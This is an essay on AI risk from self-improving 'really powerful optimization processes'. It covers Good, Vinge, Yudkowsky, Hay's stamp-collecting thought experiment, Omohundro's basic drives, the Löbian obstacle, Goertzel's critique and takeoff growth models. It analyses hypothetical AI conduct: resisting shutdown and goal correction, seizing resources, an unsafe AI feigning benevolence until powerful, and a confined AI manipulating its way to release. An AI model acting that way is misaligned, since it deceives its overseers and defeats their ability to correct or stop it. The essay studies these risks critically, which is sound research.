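# Really Powerful Optimizing Processes: the danger of self-improving AI arriving before safe goal systems

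## The argument and where it came from

A really powerful optimization process is a machine that steers the world towards some goal very effectively, whether or not it thinks or feels anything. The phrase goes back to at least 2004, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), used it for the kind of system he hoped to build and feared others would build badly.

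The argument associated with the phrase is that a program that can improve its own design might become too strong for anyone to control before anyone knows how to give a program goals that are safe for people. A developer who tightly controls one such program does nothing about the programs that other developers are building. The recommendation is therefore to give the first really strong program goals that protect people, both from itself and from whatever comes after it.

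### Why not "artificial intelligence"

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed giving a powerful AI the goal of doing, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In a "misleading terminology alert" on the first page, he warned that he was still writing "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence", although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He did not explain there why that term was more accurate. In his announcement of the paper that June, which the Foresight Institute carried as *Update to Friendly AI theory*, he combined both vocabularies, promising an account of what an "ultrapowerful superintelligent recursively self-improving optimization process" should do.

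The LessWrong Wiki's *Really powerful optimization process*, an entry on a site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, explains the term. The phrase "artificial intelligence" can lead people to picture something like a person, yet an AI with no feelings and nothing humanlike about it could still change the future drastically and in precise ways. The entry links to an imaginary example, Nick Hay's stamp-collecting device. Zack M. Davis created the entry under the title *Really Powerful Optimization Process*. An earlier wording was blunter and denied that such an AI would be a "successor-species to humanity, or a God to rule us all".

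Yudkowsky's paper contains a good example of the mistake. Some people proposed making AI safe by giving it a short list of moral rules, like the Ten Commandments. Yudkowsky complained that they imagined how an attentive human student would respond to the rules and assumed that a program would respond the same way. A human student fills in what the rules leave out by drawing on hundreds of drives and feelings, which a program lacks unless somebody builds them in.

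The name never replaced "superintelligence", even in Yudkowsky's own writing, but other people used it. Bill Hibbard, a critic of the Singularity Institute's plans, was shortening it to "RPOP" by December 2005. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, he took it to mean a non-sentient replacement for a superintelligent mind.

### What the terms mean

An optimisation process is anything that reliably pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high on some criterion. Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* uses a car as an example. If its parts were jumbled at random, the result would almost certainly not carry anyone anywhere. Arrangements of matter that people can travel in are therefore extremely improbable, and optimisation produces improbable arrangements like these. A process is more powerful the smaller the target it hits and the larger the space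 of possibilities around that target. Natural selection is an optimisation process that targets efficient replicators, and people are optimisation processes with more varied targets. Neither pursues a consistent criterion, and Yudkowsky described the label as an approximation in both cases.

The goal system is the part of a system that determines which outcomes it works towards. People can sometimes learn about a system's goals without being able to predict what it will achieve. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Inspecting Deep Blue might reveal that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones, even though nobody could tell from the inspection that it would win.

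A safe goal system must not lead an AI to harm people, and it must stay safe as the AI changes itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated the second condition with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and would therefore refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. They argued that most AIs that can foresee the results of modifying themselves should likewise keep their goals. If they are right, this helps only those who choose the right goals at the start, since a harmful goal would be just as stable. Yudkowsky calls an AI with a safe goal system "Friendly AI", the subject of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001).

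Self-improvement means that an AI increases its own ability, or that of its successors, which may in turn increase the ability to make further improvements. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky argued that almost nothing in Earth's history has worked this way. Genes accumulate, but with rare exceptions such as sexual recombination, they do not change how natural selection works. Scientists build on earlier discoveries, but with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. An AI that redesigned itself down to its code would improve the system doing the redesigning. Yudkowsky conceded that this was reasoning by analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions.

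Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years or more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over the speed in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, where "foom" was the nickname for a fast takeoff.

Finally, restraint means limiting what a system can reach or do, or how people use it, instead of relying on its goals. For example, a developer might run a program on a machine with no network connection, or let it answer questions but never act.

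### Good and Vinge

The worry is much older than the name. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", a line included in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good said that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good said this might end in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Three years later Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to reach that of a human baby, and a little more again to reach a baby Newton. The machine would then be educated, taught its own construction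 and asked to design a larger and more economical machine.

The version people usually quote is from 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

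As Gizmodo pointed out, retellings often drop that proviso, along with the paper's opening sentence. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that the survival of man "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He thought that people needed the machine soon and that their control over it would depend on its cooperation. He expected it to use vast artificial neural circuitry and thought people would probably build it in their own image, which is the picture that Yudkowsky's terminology is meant to dislodge.

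Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, discussed Good's passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that Good had described the runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not followed it to "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

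Vinge did not think governments could forbid such machines, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also doubted that confinement would work, though the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed it as a way to use the machines safely. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked at home, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to their release. He was equally doubtful about building rules into the machine, like the Laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He argued that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than one without them, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous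 model.

Vinge was less sure of all this than he sounded in his summary. He said the event might never come, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed and computer hardware stopped improving well before it matched the brain. He also thought people were still free to set the "initial conditions", though he admitted that it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

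### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He recalled in the 2004 paper that at sixteen he made a "huge philosophical blunder" about how morality works, which led him to think he only had to create a powerful self-improving optimisation process "and wave it cheerily on its way". He didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty, and even then he treated Friendly AI as a precaution.

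According to Yudkowsky's *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he was writing in 2002 about how natural selection had produced human intelligence, and he saw the two as opposites because natural selection was blind and intelligence could look ahead. A reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that his plans for AI looked rather like his account of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would be too hard for human engineers. A science-fiction story he was trying to write changed his view. It involved a device that was a physical effect restricting which outcomes could occur, rather than a mind or a form of evolution. He could now generalise from three unlike cases, each of which "squeezes the future" into a small part of what could otherwise happen.

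For Yudkowsky, this was a large change from saying that intelligence "achieves goals", because the word "goal" still brought to mind an agent that wants things. People naturally expect such an agent to ask whether its goals are wise, or to realise that its programmers meant something else, but they wouldn't expect that of a device that narrows outcomes. When he looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, by turning everything within reach into generic tools: computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

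A commenter called Roko objected to the post's generalisation, arguing that some things worth calling minds are not optimisers in this sense and that there was no evidence that minds become optimisers as they modify themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximise any fixed quantity, but stood by the insight.

As a result, Yudkowsky stopped. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates this to late 2002 and describes his having to say "I'm not ready to write code" in a field that gave no credit for it. He had always claimed to allow for the risk of a fundamental mistake, but the risk had never been real to him. He suspected the same was true of other researchers, who would answer any talk of safety by saying that a careless project would get there first. He thought they feared losing to a rival in a way that they did not fear killing six billion people by their own error. By May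 2004 his Singularity Institute had made the theory of Friendly AI a precondition for its own AI project. Its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), stated that the theory "must be sufficiently complete before the project can responsibly begin".

Rivals remained part of the argument. The 2004 paper still refers to finishing "before anyone else throws something together that only does recursive self-improvement". In a comment on the 2008 post, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued that making an AI safe would probably take longer than making one powerful, so a group that insisted on safety first was unlikely to finish first. Another reader answered that there is no point in finishing sooner with a system unless one knows that it leads somewhere good. Both remarks seem correct. If so, people who accept the argument have to put safety first even though doing so makes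 them likely to finish behind a less careful group.

### The five steps

Yudkowsky and colleagues set out most of the argument in a few pages in 2010. Here is the argument step by step, with the evidence that could count for or against each step.

1. **A strong enough optimiser imposes its goal on the world.** Malice plays no part in this. People need scarce resources to live, and an AI may have other uses for them. Nobody can run the experiment at full strength, so the evidence consists mostly of thought experiments, and their worth depends on what they assume about the goal and the machine.

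2. **Self-improvement could make an optimiser strong quickly.** Two pressures work against each other here: every improvement helps an AI to find more improvements, but the easiest ones go first. Growth models can show which pressure wins under which assumptions. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research can show which assumptions are realistic.

3. **Safe goal systems may not exist by then.** Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that somebody could reach self-improvement by tacking together parts that happen to work, without understanding why. Cheaper computing makes that easier every year, while in his view it does nothing to make goals safe. Experiments on trained models bear on this directly, since they test whether developers can give a system the goals they intend and whether those goals last.

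4. **Restraining one system leaves the others free.** Even a perfect leash holds only one machine. Hibbard turned a version of this point against Yudkowsky's own plan: if the institute's system found no coherent human wish to carry out and so declined to create a superintelligence, what would prevent other people from creating one? The relevant evidence is about how well restraint works and how widely developers apply it, and about races: models of how competitors behave, and the record of agreements to slow them down.

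5. **So the first such system should have protective goals**, meaning goals that make it both harmless itself and a defence against unsafe systems built by others. This asks for more than a safe goal system, because a harmless machine that minded its own business would leave the rest of the danger in place. It also assumes a decisive lead, an advantage large enough for one project to stop all others from building rival systems. Models of races and takeoff bear on whether anyone could get such a lead. Whether anyone should have it is partly a question of political morality, and the history of the groups that tried to build safe AI first is evidence about what happens when people act on the idea.

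The speed of takeoff affects more than the second step. A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to work on goal systems and governments more time to reach agreements. It would also make a decisive lead harder to get, because rivals could follow close behind. A fast takeoff would leave little time for research, agreements or rivals to catch up, so the outcome would depend heavily on the goals the first system already had.

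## Thought experiments about what a strong optimiser does with its goal

Nick Hay's story of a stamp-collecting device is the simplest argument that a strong optimiser would impose its goal on the world without malice.

### The stamp-collecting device

A keen stamp collector who also dabbles in AI builds a machine to collect stamps. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S.*, a biographical page, carries an abridged version of the story, in which the device works like this:

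1. The device runs for one year, during which it sends packets of data over the internet and receives others.
2. It contains a model of the universe, which gives the likelihood of each state of the world, predicts the packets that will arrive and simulates the effects of any packets the device might send.
3. For every possible sequence of packets, the model works out how the world would end up and counts the stamps collected.
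4. The device sends the sequence with the highest count.

Most sequences are gibberish and would bring in no stamps. A few are sensible bids in online auctions. But the possible sequences also include anything else a person could do through an internet connection, such as spreading viruses that take over other people's computers or writing messages that trick their readers. If one of those would produce more stamps by the end of the year than the auction bids, the device sends it. In the story, the collector turns the device on and the world stops, "filled with stamps".

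Hay anticipates the objections that the device will realise the collector did not have this in mind, ask whether there is a better goal than stamps, or be satisfied with 170,000 of them. Hay answers that we have the complete design and can check. The device does not ask itself questions, and just selects the output that leads to the most stamps.

The first objection is the most tempting, and its premise could be true. An accurate model of the universe includes an accurate model of the collector, so the device has all the information it needs about what the collector meant. But the design uses that information only to predict what the collector will do, such as pulling the plug, and how many fewer stamps it would get as a result. None of the four steps gives the device a reason to respect the collector's wishes. A designer could add a step that did, but would then have to specify those wishes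 correctly, which is the problem of building a safe goal system.

The story is this clear because the machine is impossible. It has to simulate the universe once for every possible year-long sequence of packets. An ordinary internet packet holds up to about 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits, so there are 2^12,000 different packets of that size, a number with more than 3,600 digits. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, which is fewer than the number of possible 34-byte messages. Faster computers would not make this many simulations feasible. A real system can examine only a tiny fraction of its options and needs shortcuts to decide which ones. If it had learned those shortcuts from people, it might never find the strategies that make the story frightening, or might find them only after it had become much stronger.

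Hay also skips over where the model of the universe comes from. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional theories of rational action put the agent outside its environment, where it can model every detail and doesn't need to think about itself. A real machine is part of the world it models, so the model has to fit inside the machine, and the machine has to reason about its own hardware as something that can break. The goal is also idealised, because somebody would have to write a test that recognises stamps in a complete description of the universe.

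The device never improves itself because it already finds the best sequence. The story is therefore about what a very strong optimiser would do, and gives no evidence about whether anything could become one.

### Measuring optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on an optimiser's strength in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post from October 2008. It requires a ranking of outcomes from the optimiser's point of view and a way to count them, or to weigh them by how likely they would be if no optimiser were at work. The formula is:

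optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose there are a million equally likely outcomes and a process achieves the eighth best. Picking at random would do at least as well about once in 125,000 attempts (a million divided by 8). The base-2 logarithm of 125,000 is about 17, so the process has exerted about 17 bits of optimisation. Each additional bit means hitting a target half the size, so the best outcome would be worth about 20 bits and any outcome in the top half at least one.

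The formula requires knowing what the optimiser prefers. Any string of thirty coin flips is the best possible result according to some ranking, so one could credit a coin with 30 bits of optimisation by choosing the ranking afterwards. Yudkowsky answered that one should treat something as an optimiser only if stating its aims and its power makes the whole description of events shorter. A coin that always comes up heads fails this test, because mentioning aims and power would not shorten the description "it always comes up heads".

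Yudkowsky and his readers found plenty of faults in the measure:

- It ignores effort. A process that tries a billion designs scores the same as one that finds an equally good design at the first attempt.
- It ignores the shape of the problem. Walking to the top of a single hill can score as much as finding the highest of a thousand peaks.
- The game can matter more than the player. Nobody can do better than chance at fair roulette, however clever they are.
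- Wealth and power also allow people to bring about unlikely outcomes.

Another reader objected to treating a high score as evidence that an optimiser is present. If any optimiser would have scored at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence that none is present, even though chance produces a score that high only once in 1,024 times.

Another problem is that the formula uses only the order of the outcomes, so a process that achieves the second best gets the same score whether the best was slightly or vastly better. The formula also needs a baseline, and it is often unclear what the world would look like without the optimiser. For example, a parked car is very good at avoiding pedestrians compared with a car whose controls move at random, but no better than another parked car.

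Yudkowsky accepted that nobody could calculate the measure exactly for the vast majority of real problems. He offered it as an ideal for judging practical methods. He reserved the word "intelligence" for efficient optimisation across many domains, so intelligence, unlike the measure, also depends on the effort used. No set number of bits makes an optimiser "really powerful", so applying the phrase remains a matter of judgement.

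### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would cause trouble similar to that in Hay's story. He identified a set of "drives", tendencies that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them, and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design.

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. In a talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he pointed out that a robot can't play chess once it is switched off. Being switched off therefore rates very badly by the robot's own standard, and a robot able to foresee this will act to prevent it. It will also seek space, time, matter and energy, because they help with nearly every goal, and a goal that mentions only chess gives it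 no reason to avoid hurting people while it acquires these resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that the robot would want money for chess books and tutors and could get it by robbing banks. He concluded that it would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

Omohundro's reason for expecting real systems to pursue goals this consistently came from economics. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You will spend money travelling in circles and end up where you started. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent can avoid such losses only by acting as if it maximises the average value of some fixed measure of outcomes, called its utility function. Markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that some competitor is currently exploiting, but a system that could inspect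 and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove all of them.

Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same useful means. Several have argued that the claim is weaker than it looks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes a single goal from everything an agent cares about. Staying switched on helps the robot win at chess, but if it also places a high value on obeying its owner, it may lose more than it gains by resisting the off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an analysis by Gallow, who considered agents with randomly selected desires and found biases towards some choices but no guarantees. As Omohundro expected, the biases are towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices open.

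Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the idea mathematically in 2021. As a simple illustration, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the top-ranked outcome requires staying on in three cases out of four. If staying on gave the agent a thousand outcomes to choose from, shutdown would be best in only about one ranking in a thousand.

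*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that facts about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveal little about how that agent will behave. It also objects that Turner and colleagues argued for shutdown avoidance, which falls short of catastrophe. I think the first objection is sound but limited. Developers do not draw goals at random, but they do not yet choose them precisely either. The calculation is a warning about what happens when they get a goal wrong, though counting rankings cannot establish how often they will.

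### Gandhi's pill and its exceptions

Omohundro also expected systems to protect their goals. An agent deciding whether to change its goal judges the change by the goal it has now. An agent that loves books will refuse to become one that burns them, because it foresees a future with fewer books. For the same reason, Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him want to kill people.

Yudkowsky and colleagues attached a condition to the Gandhi argument: the AI must correctly predict the results of its own modifications. Gandhi meets this condition because he knows what the pill does. An AI rewriting itself may need to make a million changes in a row without any of them having catastrophic effects. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be about 63%. An AI that wants to keep its goals may therefore still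 lose them, especially if it is an early system that understands itself poorly.

There are also cases in which changing goals would serve the old goal. Omohundro gave three in Memphis:

- The goal might refer to itself, for instance by valuing the time during which the machine's stored utility function reads zero.
- Storing the goal might take up so much memory that deleting the parts the system expects never to use is worthwhile.
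- A system might deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting them see it, an idea he credited to Carl Shulman.

He thought the first two were unlikely to matter much. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) expands on the strategic case. An AI whose goals others can at least partly observe might change them to bargain, to make promises and threats, or to resist blackmail. The exception matters most when several systems of similar strength deal with one another. A single system with a decisive lead would have much less reason to change its goals to influence others.

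A mistaken goal would be just as hard to change. Omohundro's robot would resist being given an interest in draughts, because it would then play less chess. Yudkowsky recalled that as soon as he took the problem seriously, he worried that an AI that maximises a fixed utility function "won't let anyone tamper with its utility function". He wanted a goal that programmers could correct and that would stay correctable while the AI rewrote itself.

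### The three requirements, and the problem of trusting a successor

In his 2004 paper on extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky listed three things that Friendly AI requires:

1. Solving the technical problems of keeping some well-specified property of the goal system constant while the system modifies itself. He called that property an "abstract invariant", and thought this part relatively straightforward in theory.
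2. Choosing something nice to do with the AI, which he rated as moderately difficult.
3. Designing a framework for the invariant that does not automatically wipe out the human species. "This is the hard part."

"Really Powerful Optimizing Processes" illustrates the difficulty of choosing a goal with two examples that looked harmless in training. Programmers might give an AI a reward button, which they press when the AI pleases them, and the AI might go on to cover the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. An AI that learned to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In both cases, the AI perfectly keeps a goal that its programmers were wrong to choose.

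The first requirement turned out to be less straightforward than Yudkowsky had thought. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he announced work with Marcello Herreshoff on agents that approve building successors much like themselves, with similar goals, in a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor. The two researchers ran into a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, in some formal system of logic T, that the action meets its goal. It is considering building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. It cannot check everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would hardly need the successor. It has to reason more generally that the successor will act only when T proves that the action meets the goal, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore meet the goal.

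The problem is the assumption that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system like T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. For example, if T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1, and would be useless. The AI can therefore approve its successor's actions individually, by proving each one safe itself, but it cannot approve the successor in general. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a machine rewriting its own code faces the same difficulty, since it cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound.

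The AI could trust a successor that used a weaker logic, but that successor could trust only a still weaker one, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. The 2013 paper describes some ways round this. The AI might let its successor prove theorems but not act, or put parts of its own code off limits. Two more elaborate constructions produce an endless line of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and reasoning power never falls below a set level.

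The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements that avoid this. Another way to avoid the difficulty is to stop requiring certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities.

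Demski and colleagues' simplest result is about an agent that chooses its whole plan in advance, covering every situation it might meet. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They call this result "not very satisfying", because the agent makes every decision at once and never has to trust a later one. Their version for agents that decide as they go along assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They say that such theorems are a long way from offering much practical advice.

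Recent work on self-improving language models has mostly accepted less than proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that no procedure could certify for every possible modification whether it is an improvement. Particular changes might still be certifiable. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, and concludes that the formal obstacles restrict self-improvement but don't rule it out. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the results on goal preservation as conditional and about idealised agents. It treats as open whether the goals of systems built on language models would survive many rounds of revision.

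The Löbian obstacle hinders only those who insist on proof. A careless developer or AI can build a successor, run some tests and switch it on. Yudkowsky's list of easy ways to wipe out the human species includes directed evolution, which uses no proofs and doesn't keep its target fixed. If the obstacle is serious, it makes self-improvement harder for cautious projects than for reckless ones.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

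Ben Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, which had helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When he blogged about his own work in 2010, commenters told him that building an AGI without a proof of its friendliness was essentially the same as killing everybody. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) responded to their belief that advanced AGI without something close to provable safety is highly likely to end the human race.

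Goertzel complained that he had never seen anyone lay out the argument clearly, so he reconstructed it from four premises and commented on each:

| Premise, as Goertzel put it together | His view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people | Reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so a roughly human-like set could soon drift into disregard for people | Doubtful: human values have changed a great deal and seem fairly robust |
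| A very fast takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI is intelligent enough | Possible, but only after an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and the path there would be gradual |
| A fast takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design would very probably end badly | Nobody has a good basis for an estimate yet |

He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. But he complained that the institute's supporters had shown that something scary was possible and then talked as though they had shown it was likely.

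He also doubted that provable safety was feasible. A proof about a real machine depends on the known laws of physics, which physicists revise. It also needs a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody has. He suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. GOLEM, his own design for something close to a provably safe AGI, would need far too much computing power to be built. He proposed making early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, studying their ethics by experiment, and using that much better knowledge to decide what to do next. He thought delay would also do harm, since he expected advanced AGI to cure diseases that were killing people in the meantime.

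A short paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues, also from 2010, contains replies to some of this. They said it might be possible to guarantee what an AI is trying to do, but did not promise to prove that events would turn out well. That partly answers Goertzel's point about physics, but not his point that nobody can define the goal. They also warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful, because its makers would destroy it if they knew it was unsafe. If so, experiments on robot butlers could give false comfort about the later systems, which would be the ones that mattered.

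I think Goertzel's evidence on the fragility of values is weaker than he supposed. Human values have changed a lot over the centuries, but always in human brains with much the same drives, which gives little reason to expect them to survive a move into a machine with different drives. But he was right that showing an outcome is possible doesn't show it is likely. A mind picked at random is a poor stand-in for one that developers have built and tested for a purpose, and the thought experiments supply no probabilities. Yudkowsky and colleagues were more careful on this point than Goertzel's commenters, and wrote only that a broad range of designs "could" cause human extinction.

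### Systems without a fixed goal

A more basic objection, close to the one Roko put to Yudkowsky, is that an intelligent system need not have a fixed goal about the outside world. People are an obvious example, and many turn down money and power. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, objects to Omohundro's chess robot on similar grounds. A chess program searches among chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. More computing power would make it better at chess but would never lead it to consider robbing a bank.

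This is a good objection to fears about Deep Blue, but it does not apply to Hay's device, which searches among actions in the real world and scores them by their effects there. It also does not apply to Omohundro's robot if the robot's model of the world includes its owner and its off switch. Whether the objection applies depends on the range of actions a system considers, and developers now let AI agents run programs, browse the web and send messages.

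For people, and for machines with similarly untidy motives, Omohundro relied on the pressure to become consistent. I find this the weakest part of his case. People have inconsistent preferences, but they don't keep making circular trades until they lose all their money, because they soon notice the pattern. The theorem also allows utility functions so complicated that almost any behaviour maximises one of them, and it gives no reason to expect a simple one like counting stamps. The Gandhi argument also works against him here, because a system with many half-formed concerns might foresee that becoming a strict maximiser would mean discarding some of them, and by its current standards it should refuse to change.

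Trained models are further from Hay's device than the chess robot is. Hay could rule out that the device would realise what the collector meant because he had its complete design and could see that no step did this. Nobody can do that with a large language model. Its developers train one network by adjusting billions of numbers, rather than writing a world model and a goal as separate parts, and whatever goals result are mixed in with everything else it has learned. The story therefore cannot establish that a trained model would take an instruction to collect stamps literally and pursue it regardless of the consequences, since training may well have taught it to do what people mean.

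Hay's device does show that understanding someone's wishes does not imply acting on them, so a model's ability to explain exactly what the collector wanted is not enough to show that it would act on those wishes. Researchers have to test trained models to find out whether a particular one would, and even those tests are hard to interpret. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) discusses InstrumentalEval, which scores models on six kinds of task based on the classic drives, and cautions that a model's behaviour on these tasks does not establish that it has a corresponding goal or that it would behave the same way in other contexts. To find that out, researchers would have to look inside the model.

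## Models of whether self-improvement speeds up or levels off

Hay's device is at full strength when the collector switches it on, but a real system would have to become strong first. If it did so by improving itself, how fast it became strong would depend on whether each gain in ability made the next one easier or harder to get.

### The growth equation

One equation can represent either outcome:

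dI/dt = k · I^r

I is the system's ability, dI/dt is how fast that ability rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r represents the returns. When r is 1, a system with twice the ability improves twice as fast. It improves less than twice as fast when r is below 1, and more than twice as fast when r is above 1.

If ability starts at 1, k is 0.1 and time is measured in years, every system initially improves at 10% a year.

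| Returns | Ability after t years | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| r = 1 | e^(0.1t) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| r = 2 | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1t) | 2 | 10 | grows without limit |

With r = 0.5 the system never stops improving, but by year ten its growth rate has fallen from 10% a year to under 7%. With r = 2 the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

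Halfway through, the three systems are still close together and would be hard to tell apart with a noisy benchmark. Ord (2026) goes further in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showing that returns measured over a limited range cannot establish whether growth would run away, because that depends on returns at levels of ability nobody has reached.

Ability also has no natural unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Many economists avoid this problem by modelling efficiency, the amount of computing a system needs for a given task. Ord points out that these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence.

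### Why no real system follows the steepest curve to its end

A self-improving AI's ability may have a ceiling set by its hardware, its type of algorithm or the available data. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.

Ord's more original point concerns how long each round of self-improvement takes. He calls the time needed to design, build and test a successor the generation time. In a toy model from 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the researchers become infinitely fast at the end of year four. This requires rounds that can become arbitrarily short. If rounds have a minimum length, only a finite number fit into any finite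 period, and each adds a finite amount.

A minimum generation time still allows very fast growth. If Solomonoff's rounds could not go below three months, about how long a large training run can take today, his computers would settle into doubling every three months, or growing sixteenfold a year. Ord expects a similar pattern, in which growth speeds up while AI takes over the work from people, continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, and flattens out as ability approaches its ceiling. It is therefore little comfort that the infinite curve is impossible, since the flattening could begin far above human ability. Ord doubts that growth will get that far. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he argued that self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion.

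### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. He used the example again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape. Whether the reaction grows depends on k (unrelated to the k in the growth equation), the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, so when the team added the 57th, they had inserted cadmium-covered rods to absorb neutrons.

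That day they pulled out one rod six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would not level off. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Those roughly 14 doublings raised the count about 16,000-fold.

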